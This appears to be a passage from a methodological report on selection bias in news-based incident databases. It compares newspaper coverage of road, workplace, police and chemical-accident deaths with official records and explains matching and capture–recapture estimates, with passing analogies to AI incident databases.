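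Lazarus and colleagues also found a difference by race. Stations reported 7 of 215 sudden deaths of White infants (3.3%) and 3 of 297 sudden deaths of Black infants (1.0%). They reported 7 of 17 homicides of White infants and 8 of 41 homicides of Black infants. After the researchers adjusted for cause of death, the coverage rate for White infants was 2.5 times the rate for Black infants, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.2. The interval is wide because only 25 infant deaths made the news. The researchers also had to judge race partly from pictures, and they did not adjust for other factors, such as how far the family lived from a television station. Still, a parent who relied on these stations would have got the wrong idea of who was most at risk, because Black infants accounted for 58% of the sudden deaths in the official records but only 3 of the 10 in the news.

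### Official records miss diseases too

Foster told Cottrill that occupational disease was virtually invisible in Alberta's news. Yet Barnetson reports that of the 904 work-related deaths Canadian compensation boards recorded in 2016, 542 were from disease and 312 from physical injury. The Government of Alberta's *Workplace injury, illness and fatality statistics* show that illness caused half of the province's accepted deaths in 2021, excluding those from COVID-19. Newspapers therefore over-report only sudden deaths at work and miss most of the others.

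Compensation boards also miss many of these deaths. Workers have to show that their illness came from the job, which is hard when a cancer appears twenty years after they breathed in asbestos. Some never learn that they were exposed. Barnetson estimates that work kills 10 to 13 times as many Canadians as the official figures show, mostly because of unreported disease. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, estimates deaths from disease instead of relying on claims. Its *Information on work-related injuries and ill health by gender* gives about 13,000 deaths a year linked to past exposures at work, compared with roughly 124 workers who died from injuries in 2024/25.

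To see how this affects the comparison, write p for the chance that an event gets into the newspapers and q for the chance that it gets into the official records. For two types of event, A and B, the comparison measures

(p_A ÷ p_B) ÷ (q_A ÷ q_B)

If newspapers and official statistics both over-represent the same type of injury, comparing them makes the newspapers look less biased than they are. Suppose Canadian newspapers ran 19 articles about sudden deaths at work for every one about a death from disease. The official counts are 312 sudden deaths and 542 deaths from disease, so the odds ratio would be 33. But if the real total is 10,000 deaths and the missing ones are all from disease, the odds ratio would be about 590. Checking an AI incident database against lawsuits would have the same problem, because lawsuits also over-represent sudden harms with an identifiable cause.

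Official records also miss ordinary injuries. In a survey of Alberta workers, 69% of those with a disabling injury had not reported it to the compensation board (Barnetson, 2018, *Making Alberta workplaces safer*). The Parkland Institute's *Vast majority of Alberta workplace injuries not reported* puts the real number of injuries in 2016 at over 170,000, compared with 45,543 in government statistics. In six US states, compensation systems missed over 180,000 injuries that led to lost time, and the main government survey missed almost 340,000, according to a study cited in *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made*.

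Correcting only the number of injuries would raise Alberta's odds ratio for deaths from about 1,150 to 4,300. If the province's real death toll were also ten times the official one, the ratio would fall to 430. That is close to the 400 from the rounder numbers only by coincidence, and it would average sudden deaths, which newspapers often report, with deaths from disease, which they hardly report.

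## Matching deaths one by one to news reports

The comparisons in the previous section show that newspapers are more likely to report deaths than injuries, but not how many deaths they miss. Researchers measure the coverage rate by searching the news for a report of each death in a reference record. Official records usually give the victim's age, sex and place of death, so researchers can also see which of these made a report more likely.

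Matching is less affected by an incomplete reference record than comparing totals is. Suppose 1,000 workers die in accidents and the official record lists 800 of them. Newspapers report 400 of the deaths, 320 on the record and 80 not on it. Dividing the 400 reported deaths by the 800 official ones would give a coverage rate of 50%, while dividing the 320 matched deaths by 800 gives the correct 40%. Matching gives a wrong answer only if newspapers report the missing deaths at a different rate from the recorded ones. If they had reported 160 of the 200 missing deaths instead of 80, the true rate would have been 48%, but matching would still have given 40%.

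### Cyclists and motorcyclists in London

For *Trends in local newspaper reporting of London cyclist fatalities 1992-2012* (2016), Macmillan, Roberts and colleagues started from police records of 325 cyclists and 893 motorcyclists who died on London's roads. They searched the archive of the *Evening Standard*, the city's largest local daily, for words such as "cyclist" and "killed", and read the 3,916 results. They linked articles to deaths by comparing the date, the place, the victim's age and sex, and the other vehicle involved. The article did not have to name the victim, but a remark about how many women had died while cycling that year was too vague to count. A death counted as covered if the newspaper mentioned it within two years. When two of the researchers checked the same 70 deaths, they agreed on 97%.

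| Years | Cyclists' deaths | Reported | Coverage rate | Motorcyclists' deaths | Reported | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1994 | 51 | 3 | 6% | 109 | 3 | 3% |
| 1995–1997 | 47 | 3 | 6% | 91 | 1 | 1% |
| 1998–2000 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 143 | 1 | 1% |
| 2001–2003 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 201 | 3 | 1% |
| 2004–2006 | 48 | 15 | 31% | 134 | 19 | 14% |
| 2007–2009 | 43 | 32 | 74% | 130 | 13 | 10% |
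| 2010–2012 | 40 | 31 | 78% | 85 | 4 | 5% |

Macmillan and colleagues mostly published percentages, and the numbers of reported deaths in the table follow from those.

The newspaper reported 3 cyclists' deaths in the first three years and 31 in the last three, a tenfold rise. Over the same periods, the police count fell from 51 to 40. That fall could easily be chance, and Macmillan and colleagues call the number of deaths stable, so the tenfold rise came from a change in coverage. The 55% increase in AIID incidents from 2024 to 2025 is much smaller than this change.

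The number of cycle trips in London roughly doubled over the period, so deaths per trip fell by about 60%, but deaths reported in the newspaper rose about fivefold per trip. A researcher who divided the newspaper's count by the number of trips would still have concluded that cycling was becoming much more dangerous.

Someone relying on the *Evening Standard* would have missed an increase in motorcyclist deaths. These more than doubled, from 91 in 1995–1997 to 201 in 2001–2003, but the newspaper reported only one in the first period and three in the second. Over the next three years, deaths fell by a third while the number reported rose to 19.

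Macmillan and colleagues included motorcyclists as a control, because a general rise in the newspaper's interest in road deaths should have increased its coverage of both groups. After adjustment for the victim's age and sex, the part of London and the other vehicle, a cyclist's death in 2004–2006 was 5.3 times as likely to be reported as one in 1992–1994, and a motorcyclist's death was 4.9 times as likely. This first rise may therefore have had little to do with cycling. By 2010–2012 the figures were 13.2 for cyclists and 1.7 for motorcyclists, which suggests that most of the lasting rise was specific to cyclists. The estimate of 13.2 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4 to 40) because the newspaper reported only three cyclists' deaths in the first period.

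The most likely explanation is that cycling had become a political subject. The share of Londoners who cycled to work rose from 2.5% in 2001 to 4.3% in 2011, and the city's politicians were promoting cycling. The newspaper also began to campaign. Between 1992 and 2003, 1 of its 14 articles about cyclists' deaths had a headline that called for safer cycling or criticised the roads, compared with 30 of 84 between 2004 and 2012.

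Campaigns also brought old deaths back into the news. The average number of articles about each reported death rose from 1.2 in 1992–2002 to 4.3 in 2003–2012, and eight victims each appeared in at least ten articles. Counting articles instead of deaths would therefore have exaggerated the rise even more.

These results fit poorly with the idea that failures get less coverage as they become familiar. Coverage of cyclists' deaths rose as cycling became much more familiar in London. But the deaths remained rare, at about 15 a year, while more readers cycled or knew someone who did. Motorcyclists died almost three times as often, but the newspaper reported few of their deaths. A rare death in a common activity may be more newsworthy than a common death or a death in an activity that few readers care about.

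### Which deaths, and where

The *Evening Standard* covered 41% of cyclists' deaths in central London and 20% of those in the outer boroughs. It covered 40% of women's deaths and 23% of men's. The rate was 33% for collisions with lorries and 19% for those with cars or taxis. The paper covered only 8% of deaths among cyclists aged 65 or over.

Some of these differences may explain others, for example if more of the deaths in central London involved lorries. Macmillan and colleagues therefore combined cyclists with motorcyclists and adjusted each feature for the others. After adjustment, a death in central London was 1.5 times as likely to be reported as one in outer London, a woman's death 1.35 times as likely as a man's, and a death involving a lorry 1.3 times as likely as one involving a car. The last two differences could be due to chance. All three are small compared with the change over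 time, so the year of a death would have been more useful for correcting the newspaper's count than anything about the victim.

Newspaper coverage of deaths can depend heavily on the type of death. *Comparison of newspaper information to official data sources for violent deaths* (2007) matched newspaper articles from Utah to the state's records of violent deaths. Newspapers covered 94% of homicides, 12% of suicides and 6% of deaths for which the medical examiner could not determine the intent. This fits the theory that blame attracts coverage, since a homicide has a culprit. But many editors also avoid reporting suicides because they fear that readers will imitate them.

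Reporting rates in one country may be a poor guide to those in another. *Coverage of suicide deaths in newspapers and perceptions of suicide loss survivors* drew on interviews with relatives of 155 people in India who had died by suicide, and estimated that newspapers had reported 39% of the deaths. The estimate was 29% in Tamil Nadu and 47% in Uttar Pradesh. Relatives may have forgotten an article or never seen it, so the real rates could be higher and the contrast with Utah greater.

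Macmillan and colleagues also matched deaths in three smaller English cities, where coverage was high from the start.

| City and years | Cyclists' deaths | Coverage rate | Motorcyclists' deaths | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1998–2012 | 16 | 81% | 52 | 79% |
| Bristol, 1997–2012 | 11 | 100% | 36 | 83% |
| Cambridge, 1992–2012 | 13 | 100% | 6 | 100% |

At most about one cyclist a year died in each city, few enough for a local newspaper to report every death. Coverage in Bristol could hardly rise further, so a tenfold increase in reports there would have meant a real increase in deaths. But 11 deaths is a small sample. Even if the *Bristol Post* reported only 76% of cyclists' deaths in the long run, it would report all 11 about one time in twenty.

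The researchers checked only one newspaper in each place. London also has local weeklies, which may have reported many of the deaths that the *Evening Standard* left out. The difference between London and Bristol could therefore be partly because the London newspaper serves seven million people and the Bristol one serves a few hundred thousand.

A wider search can raise coverage and also reduce the differences between types of death. Rainey and Runyan (1992), in *Newspapers*, compared clippings with medical examiners' records and found that newspapers had covered 96% of 45 deaths in house fires and 78% of 58 drownings of children. The television stations in Georgia mentioned earlier covered 20% of children's deaths in fires and 8% of their drownings. The stations were therefore 2.5 times as likely to cover a fire death as a drowning, while the newspapers were only 1.2 times as likely. As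 coverage approaches 100%, journalists' preferences have less effect on which deaths a search finds. The two studies are decades apart and differ in other ways, so the wider search is probably only part of the reason for the smaller gap in the newspapers.

### Size and attention in reports of protests

Studies of individual deaths show little about how coverage depends on the size of an event, because nearly every case is the same size. Sociologists have better evidence from protests, which range from a dozen people to hundreds of thousands. Organisers often need a permit, so the police have a record of many protests that no journalist attended.

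In *Images of Protest* (1996), McCarthy, McPhail and Smith used such records to list demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991, then looked for each one in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the news programmes of three national television networks. Most demonstrations received no coverage. The best predictors of coverage were a demonstration's size and whether its subject was already getting a lot of media attention.

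The effect of size, checked against a real list of events, supports Galtung and Ruge's prediction about severity. The effect of attention supports their idea of continuity, that a subject in the headlines tends to stay there. It also fits what happened in London, where the *Evening Standard* began to report cyclists' deaths regularly once cycling was a public issue.

Attention could also increase the number of protests, because organisers who want publicity may choose a subject that journalists already care about. A newspaper archive would show more reports whether the number of protests rose or journalists covered a larger share of them. Permit records let researchers count protests separately and see which of these happened, or whether both did. But the records miss spontaneous protests and probably include some that were never held.

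In 2004 Earl, Martin, McCarthy and Soule reviewed this research in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action*. They concluded that the type of event, the news organisation and the issue all affect which protests newspapers report, but that newspapers generally get basic facts right, such as when and where a protest took place. Selection bias was therefore the larger problem for researchers who needed only those facts.

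### Farm accidents in the American Midwest

*Comparison of agricultural injuries reported in the media* (New-Aaron, Semin and colleagues, 2019) describes an unusually wide search for news of accidents. The researchers used a clipping service and Google Alerts to look for farm accidents in seven Midwestern states, which have about 1,700 newspapers, magazines and trade journals. They searched for 1,040 combinations of terms, such as "tractor overturn" and "grain bin death". From January 2012 to June 2017 they found 462 fatal and 584 non-fatal injuries.

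For 2012–2015, they compared the deaths at work found by news monitoring with the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, the US government's count of deaths from injuries at work. News monitoring had found 280 deaths and the census 282.

The totals are very close, but New-Aaron and colleagues could not check whether they covered the same people. The census relies on documents from coroners, police departments and other agencies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries* explains that many of these agencies provide documents only if the Bureau uses them for statistics and keeps individual cases confidential. Outsiders therefore usually get only totals.

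Even the totals suggest that the lists differ. News monitoring found 41 deaths from falls and 121 deaths of people struck by something, while the census had 27 and 117. So at least 18 of the deaths in the news were either missing from the census or in a different category there. New-Aaron and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the proportions in each category, but lists with similar proportions can still contain different people.

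Errors in state counts can also cancel out in a regional total. The Great Plains Center for Agricultural Health (2019) compared newspaper clippings with the census for 2011, state by state. The clippings included more deaths than the census in some states and fewer in all the others. The centre concluded that clippings were not a highly reliable way to find all farm deaths.

Gorucu, Weichelt and Pate (2019), in *Fatal agricultural injuries in Pennsylvania, 2015-2017*, compared a state list, which draws partly on death certificates, with AgInjuryNews, a national collection of news reports about farm injuries. Together the lists contained 104 deaths. The state list had 73% of them, or about 76, and AgInjuryNews had 53%, or about 55. These counts add up to 131, which is 27 more than the total, so only about 27 deaths were on both lists. AgInjuryNews therefore missed about 49 of the 76 deaths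 on the state list.

The two Pennsylvania lists also differed in whom they included. The news list had higher proportions of women and road deaths, while the state list had a higher proportion of victims from Anabaptist communities, such as the Amish. Some of the mismatch came from different rules, such as how long after an accident a death could still count, so a death missing from one list had not always been overlooked.

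### How much likelier was a death to be recorded?

The Midwestern study also gives an estimate of the effect of severity. According to New-Aaron and colleagues, about 500 farm injuries occur for every death, and news monitoring found 584 injuries for 462 deaths. The inclusion probability of a death divided by that of an injury is then:

(462 ÷ 584) ÷ (1 ÷ 500) = 0.79 × 500 ≈ 396

A death was therefore about 400 times as likely as an injury to enter the database, which is close to the rounder of the odds ratios for Alberta. The news total for deaths nearly equals the official total, so monitoring may have found almost every death. If it did, it found about one injury in 400. If it found only half the deaths, it found about one injury in 800.

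The weakest number in this calculation is the 500 injuries per death, which comes from a study of Finnish farming. American farms have different machinery and livestock, and may have more or fewer minor injuries for each death. The ratio also depends on what counts as an injury. Only about one in five of the injuries in the Finnish figure kept someone from working for more than a month. Counting only those gives about 100 injuries per death, and the ratio falls to about 80 if we generously assume that every injury in the news was that serious.

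Cases involving young children push the result in the other direction. Of the 577 non-fatal injuries for which the researchers knew the victim's age group, 228 were to children aged ten or under. Journalists may find these accidents especially newsworthy, but a national centre for children's safety on farms was also collecting such cases and shared them with the researchers. Without this age group, the database would have 403 deaths and 349 injuries, and the ratio would be about 580. Part of the pattern came from where people had looked, as with the AIID's cluster of cases from Kosovo.

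Where an accident happened seems to have mattered as well. Of the non-fatal injuries with a known location, 61% happened on a road or otherwise off the farm, compared with 30% of the deaths. Police attend road crashes and often tell reporters about them. A farmer who loses a finger in a barn may go to hospital without anyone else hearing about it, but a death on the farm brings in a coroner and usually leads to an obituary.

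### Deaths that official lists miss

The news list and the census in the Midwest were not independent, because the government uses news reports to compile the census. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *First National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries Reported by BLS* (1993) reports which documents officials had for the 6,083 deaths they counted in 1992. Officials generally required two independent documents, or one document and a follow-up questionnaire, before they accepted that someone had died from an injury at work.

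Shortly before, Stout and Bell's *Effectiveness of Source Documents for Identifying Fatal Occupational Injuries* had summarised ten state studies of how many such deaths each official source captured. In each state, researchers combined several sources into one list without duplicates, then calculated the share of the list that each source had found. The comparison did not include news reports.

| Source | Share of deaths in the 1992 census | Average share in the state studies |
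|---|---|---|
| Death certificates | 93% | 81% |
| Coroners and medical examiners | 62% | 32% to 90% (range) |
| Workers' compensation | 40% | 57% |
| News reports | 34% | not included |
| Federal workplace safety regulator (OSHA) | 32% | 32% |

In 1992, officials had news reports for slightly more deaths than they had OSHA reports for, partly because OSHA does not cover some workers, such as the self-employed. The 34% figure probably understates the share of deaths that American newspapers covered, because officials who already had a death certificate and a coroner's report had little reason to look for a clipping.

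The Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses news reports as a source of data on fatal work injuries. Its *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries Summary, 2024* (2026) counts 5,070 deaths, and its chart *Sources of data on fatal work injuries, 2024* lists 2,403 news reports among the documents. That is 47 reports per 100 deaths, though some deaths may have had more than one.

The figures from the state studies are, if anything, too high, because each state's combined list left out deaths that none of the sources recorded. Counting those deaths would lower each source's share. Even so, death certificates missed 19% of known deaths on average, and in one state medical examiners' records included only 32% of them.

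The main problem with death certificates was the question asking whether the person was injured at work. People who fill in certificates have no national definition to follow, and only 75% of the certificates that states first received for the 1992 census said "at work". According to *Representativeness of deaths identified* (1991), certificates were especially likely to miss work-related deaths in traffic and on farms. *Comparison of Two Methodologies to Measure Agricultural Occupational Fatalities* (1990) estimated that a national system for counting deaths at work may have missed 20% of those in farming.

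This affects matching studies too. Newspapers often report fatal crashes, so traffic deaths may be more likely than average to appear in the news. They may also be less likely to appear in an official record of deaths at work. Matching from that record would then underestimate newspaper coverage, as in the example where the true rate was 48% but matching gave 40%.

The census leaves out some deaths because of how it defines work. *National datasets fall short in capturing agricultural production deaths*, in the *High Plains Journal*, reports that researchers used AgInjuryNews to find farm deaths missing from the census, including children who died on farms and people in crashes with farm equipment on public roads. It can also be unclear whether a tractor driver who died on a road was working. A news-based list can include all these people, and someone trying to make farms safer would want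 them included. But the list may then contain more deaths than the census without being a more complete list of deaths at work.

Killings by the police are a clearer case of official undercounting. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared national death records for 2015 with *The Counted*, a database that *Guardian* journalists compiled mostly from local news. The researchers removed cases that did not meet the official definition, such as a police officer's killing of a family member, and then matched the remaining names to death certificates.

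| | On the official list | Not on the official list |
|---|---|---|
| In the *Guardian*'s database | 487 | 599 |
| Not in the *Guardian*'s database | 36 | about 44 (estimated) |

The estimate of 44 comes from capture–recapture, a method that uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many events are on neither. The official list had 523 deaths, and the *Guardian* had found 487 of them, or 93.1%. If it also found 93.1% of the deaths missing from the official list, its 1,086 deaths are 93.1% of all deaths. The real total is then 1,086 ÷ 0.931, or about 1,166. The two lists together had 1,122 deaths, which leaves 44 on neither. The official list had only 44.9% of the estimated total.

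The official list had about half as many deaths as the *Guardian*'s, mainly because coroners and medical examiners often failed to write on the death certificate that the police were involved. Someone who trusted the official list and compared only the totals would have wrongly concluded that the *Guardian* had doubled the true number. Some deaths were much more likely than others to be missing from the official list. Deaths that did not involve a gun, such as those from Tasers, had 68 times higher odds of being missing than gun deaths, and deaths in the poorest fifth of counties had 10 times the odds of those in the richest fifth.

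The estimate of 44 assumes that the two lists are independent, which is doubtful because reporters and coroners both get much of their information from the police. A death in which the police concealed their part could be missing from both lists, and the true total would then be higher than 1,166. Feldman and colleagues also couldn't examine which kinds of death the *Guardian* had missed. The *Guardian*'s high coverage is probably due in large part to the subject. Each case was a death with an identifiable agent, public interest in police violence was intense at the time, and a team of journalists was searching nationwide for reports.

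## Industrial accident databases built from news, and how much they overlap

Researchers could check news reports of London's road deaths against a police list, but Wood and Fabbri (2019), in *Challenges and opportunities for assessing global progress in reducing chemical accident risks*, note that no official international database of chemical accidents exists and that one is unlikely to appear soon. Two organisations have instead compiled databases from the news, much as the editors of AI incident databases do. One covers the whole world, and the other covers the United States, where several federal agencies also count chemical accidents.

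### The Joint Research Centre's worldwide collection

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, has collected news reports of chemical accidents worldwide since 2017. Its staff find them mainly through alerts from the JRC's news-monitoring service, according to *JRC Annual Analysis of chemical accidents in the media 2017-2018* (Wood, 2019). They include any release of a chemical from a fixed site, a pipeline, an offshore platform or a vehicle, even if it did no harm. One entry is an oil leak from a refinery's pipeline in Ivory Coast that engineers contained with no reported damage. Since 2018, staff have also rated each incident as limited, locally serious or catastrophic.

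*JRC study of chemical accidents in the media during 2016-2017, for OECD* (Guana) reports that a first study found 667 incidents in the twelve months to September 2017. For calendar year 2017, Wood gives 806 incidents in the text and 801 in a chart. A later presentation, *Understanding our chemical accident risks* (Wood, 2020), gives figures for the next three years.

| Year | All incidents | Incidents in OECD countries | Incidents elsewhere | Deaths in OECD countries | Deaths elsewhere |
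|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,137 | 700 | 437 | 90 | 1,061 |
| 2019 | 1,279 | 715 | 566 | 228 | 1,022 |
| 2020 | 1,091 | 589 | 502 | 189 | 936 |

The JRC's count rose by about 41% between 2017 and 2018, the collection's second year. Better searching probably explains some of the increase. In the EU and the countries closely tied to it, the count rose from 304 to 416, but the number of major accidents that governments there report to the Commission has stayed at around 30 a year since 1994. This comparison is only suggestive, because the official list covers serious accidents at sites with large amounts of dangerous substances, so small leaks could have become more common without affecting it.

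The JRC has also revised its figures. An early chart for the first nine months of 2018 shows 1,049 limited incidents, 128 locally serious ones and 18 catastrophes, for a total of 1,195. That is more than the later total for the whole year, so staff must have removed some records or changed what they counted.

Wood thinks some incidents are likely missing, because the search terms may not find them and because journalists in some countries may report chemical accidents less often than those in others. Wood assumes the searches work best for fatal accidents. Wood and Fabbri add that news reports usually contain only what reporters could learn within hours or days of an accident. They consider the reports reasonably reliable about deaths, injuries, evacuations and pollution, but long-term illness appears too late to be included.

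The gap in coverage between countries could be very large. From 2018 to 2020, the collection has about one death for every four incidents in OECD countries, most of which are rich, and two deaths for every incident elsewhere. Wood and Fabbri found a similar contrast in the 2017 data and took it as evidence that rich countries' safety measures had largely succeeded in reducing deaths. They may be right, but the same contrast would appear if the searches missed most of the minor accidents in poorer countries. If accidents were equally deadly everywhere and the collection had every death, there would have been about 12,000 incidents outside the OECD in those three years, but the collection has only 1,505. The real number is probably between the two, and we can't tell where from the collection alone.

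Incomplete data can still be useful for warnings. During the COVID-19 pandemic, JRC staff counted 46 fires linked to oxygen treatment in hospitals, 26 of them fatal. They published a bulletin in January 2021, and Wood reports that their intervention led the World Health Organization to add advice on oxygen to its guidance that April. The true share of fatal fires was probably well below 57%, since small fires that nurses put out would rarely make the news.

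The JRC also has a public register of the worst accidents, *Worldwide disasters*. Most entries qualify by the severity of their consequences, but staff added a few because they significantly affected public perception beyond national borders. The JRC doesn't link to the register's sources and warns that some of them contradict each other.

### The US Chemical Incident Tracker

The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, an alliance of environmental, health and labour groups, has systematically tracked news of chemical incidents in the United States since January 2021. It wants stricter regulation and started the tracker partly to show how often these incidents happen. According to its *Methodology*, staff read daily media reports, look for further details, and include leaks, spills, fires and explosions that involve hazardous chemicals. Every entry links to a source, such as a news story,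 a trade publication or a fire department's Facebook page.

Road and rail incidents must meet a stricter test. The rules first require an injury, a death, an evacuation or an order to stay indoors, but later they also allow a road closure to qualify. This inconsistency could matter because police may close a road after a spill that hurts nobody. A hurricane that damages many plants counts as one incident unless reports identify the plants. The map leaves out incidents that staff cannot locate precisely.

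The coalition calls its total conservative because the media don't report every incident. Atkin, a climate journalist, puts the coalition's count for 2023 at 322 or more. By September 2025 the coalition had recorded more than 1,246 incidents since the start of 2021, including over 130 in 2025, according to Environmental Justice Health Alliance's *Chemical Incident Tracker updated after EPA deletes data* (2025).

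The tracker's counts for past years have changed too. In early 2023 the coalition had more than 475 incidents since April 2020, 224 of them from the previous year, according to Earthjustice's *New Map Shows Toxic Chemical Releases, Fires, and Explosions*. By that November it had over 825 since January 2021, including over 270 from 2023, according to Coming Clean's *Over 270 hazardous chemical incidents have occurred in the United States* (2023). That leaves about 555 for 2021 and 2022, more than the 475 or so it had earlier counted over a longer period, so the coalition must have added old incidents or broadened its criteria. The 322 incidents for 2023 are 44% above the early figure of 224, but 16% above the revised average of about 278 a year.

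### What federal agencies count

The US government has several lists of chemical accidents, which vary widely in size. The National Response Center, a hotline run by the Coast Guard, took about 30,000 calls a year covering some 25,000 separate incidents, according to the Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center's *Feasibility of Using Federal Incident Databases to Measure and Improve Chemical Safety* (2002). Most incidents on a list this long can be very small. Of the 8,315 oil spills the Coast Guard recorded in 1998, 96% were under 100 gallons, and the other 4% accounted for 96% of the oil.

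The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects accident reports under its Risk Management Program, which regulates sites that hold large quantities of certain dangerous substances. China Daily, citing EPA data, reports roughly 150 serious incidents a year at more than 11,000 sites. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, has required companies to report them since March 2020. Its rule applies to releases from fixed sites that cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage (CSB, 2022).

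| List | What it covers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| National Response Center | First reports of spills and releases | about 25,000 a year, around 2002 |
| Chemical Incident Tracker | Incidents in news and other public reports | at least 322 in 2023; over 130 by September 2025 |
| Risk Management Program | Serious accidents at regulated sites | roughly 150 a year |
| Chemical Safety Board | Releases from fixed sites that kill, seriously injure or cause substantial damage | 83 in 2021; 133 in 2025 |

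The CSB figures come from PCI's *Reported Chemical Accidents Rise 60% Since 2021* (2026), an article in a trade magazine for the coatings industry. For 2021–2025 as a whole, the news tracker has about twice as many incidents as the CSB, according to Coming Clean's *Serious chemical accidents are rising in the U.S. and getting more dangerous*. The tracker includes transport accidents and evacuations in which nobody was hurt, which companies don't have to report to the CSB. It may also lack some of the CSB's incidents, because they may never have made the news.

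Most chemical incidents are missing from both. *Assessing Hazardous Chemical Accidents* (Lindemann, Loonen and colleagues, 2026) combined the tracker with federal databases and counted 102,177 incidents from 2021 to 2024. Only 1,033 of these, or 1%, were releases that threatened public health. The tracker has about 1,100 incidents for those years, so it may be fairly complete for threats to the public, but it has only about 1% of all incidents.

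The tracker and the CSB also show different trends. The CSB's count rose by 60% between 2021 and 2025. The tracker had 322 incidents for 2023 but only 130 for 2025 by mid-September. At that rate, it would have about 180 for all of 2025, unless staff later added many more.

Better reporting by companies may explain part of the CSB's increase. The board expected about 200 reports a year but received just over 150 in the first 25 months, according to J. J. Keller's *Agency publicly posts facility-submitted data on releases* (2022). Either that forecast was too high or many companies were not reporting. Companies were probably already likely to report a death, so if they gradually learned about the rule, reports of less serious accidents should have increased faster. Reported accidents with a death or serious injury rose from 60 to 91, or 52%, and the others did rise faster, from 23 to 42, or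 83%. The numbers are small, though, and more accidents may also have happened.

The EPA's data have not settled whether accidents are declining. In the Inside Climate News article *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*, an EPA spokesperson said that accidents at regulated sites had clearly declined between 2014 and 2023. Jeff Ruch of the campaign group PEER replied that the previous administration had used the same data and reached the opposite conclusion.

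### Errors in the official data

Federal data may be too unreliable to serve as a reference record. In 2013 reporters at the *Dallas Morning News* spent three months examining the data after an explosion killed 15 people in the town of West, Texas. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *A laurel to The Dallas Morning News* (2013) reports that they found about nine in ten of the National Response Center's records inaccurate in some way. The *New York Times* had cited the centre's figure of 1,270 deaths from chemical accidents in 2012, but 907 of those deaths did not involve chemicals and 137 were part of training exercises, which leaves 226. The data also undercounted some deaths, recording a 2005 bus fire that killed 23 people as a single death.

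The reporters then searched three other federal databases for 158 potentially serious Texas accidents from the centre's records and found only 12% of them. In California they found 10%. The other databases may have missed real accidents, or callers may have exaggerated minor ones. Both probably happened, since the centre records what callers say at first and doesn't go back to check.

The CSB's list has a similar weakness. PEER's *Industrial Chemical Accidents Rise Amid Safety Rollbacks* (2026) argues that it probably understates the harm, because companies file one report within four hours and don't have to update it. A worker who dies of burns the next week might never be counted as a death. A newspaper can report that death later, if its reporters follow the story.

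Agencies can also take official data offline. In April 2025 the EPA removed a public tool that let people search for hazardous sites near their homes and read the sites' accident reports. The coalition later added the sites to its own map, using a list the EPA had released under a freedom of information request. Many of the longitudes in the list had no minus sign, which would put a Texas plant in Asia. The coalition deleted the records it knew were wrong. Some of the accident data is still available from the Data Liberation Project, an independent archive.

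### Seven databases of the same accidents

Researchers can compare several lists if no single one is complete. The JRC did this in *An Analysis of the Database Coverage of Industrial Accidents* (1995), long before it began its news collection. The study combined records from seven databases of accidents involving hazardous materials in Europe from 1984 to 1992. After merging duplicates, it had 535 accidents, 107 of them fatal. Seventy percent of the 535 accidents appeared in only one database.

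If each accident that appeared in more than one database was in exactly two, the average database had 19% of the 535 accidents. If each was in all seven, the average was 40%. Someone who used one typical database would therefore have missed more than half of the recorded accidents. The study concludes that a single database has at best about 30% of the accidents, but the overlap doesn't establish that limit, since one large database could have all 535 and the other six could together have 30% of them.

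### Capture–recapture

Researchers can also use capture–recapture on accident databases, as Feldman and colleagues did on lists of killings by the police. Suppose that one database has 200 accidents, another has 300, and 60 are in both. The second database has found 60 of the first one's 200, or 30%. If it has found 30% of all other accidents too, then its 300 are 30% of the total, and the total is 1,000:

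total = (accidents on list A × accidents on list B) ÷ accidents on both = 200 × 300 ÷ 60 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 440 different accidents, so about 560 are on neither. Biologists developed this method to count animals. They mark and release one catch of fish, then check how many fish in a second catch have the mark. Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used the method in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a Danish fjord.

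As with the police killings, the estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, which they aren't if their editors read the same news. Suppose the real total is still 1,000, but shared news raises the overlap from 60 to 120. The estimate falls to 200 × 300 ÷ 120 = 500. The lists now contain 380 different accidents, so their editors would think they had 76% of the total when they had 38%. The two main AI databases both rely on news, so an estimate based on their overlap is likely to be too low for the same reason.

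Specialisation has the opposite effect. If one database mostly covers France and the other mostly Germany, they will share few accidents even if each is nearly complete for its own country, and the estimate will be much too high.

Errors in the records or in matching them also distort the estimate. If 100 of the 300 entries on the second list are training exercises, the estimate should be 200 × 200 ÷ 60, or about 667, and using all 300 makes it too high by half. If a researcher misses 20 of the 60 shared cases because the lists give different dates, the estimate rises to 1,500. Both lists must also cover the same period and define an accident the same way. Even without any of these problems, chance could easily move the estimate of 1,000 by nearly 200 in either direction.

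The method can work well with suitable records. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, applied it to deaths from injuries at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate recorded 171 deaths, the national register of causes of death recorded 141, and 98 were on both lists. This gives an estimated total of 171 × 141 ÷ 98, or 246. The two lists together contained 214 deaths, so the estimate implies that about 32 were missing from both. When the researchers added two registers of compensation claims, they found 32 more deaths.

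That exact match was partly luck. Pairing the inspectorate's list with one of the compensation registers gave an estimate of 265, and all four lists may have missed a few deaths. But the Norwegian lists had an advantage over news-based lists. Employers had to notify the inspectorate, while the register of causes of death relied mainly on death certificates, so the two didn't depend on the same person noticing the death. Every resident also had an identification number, which made matching much more reliable.

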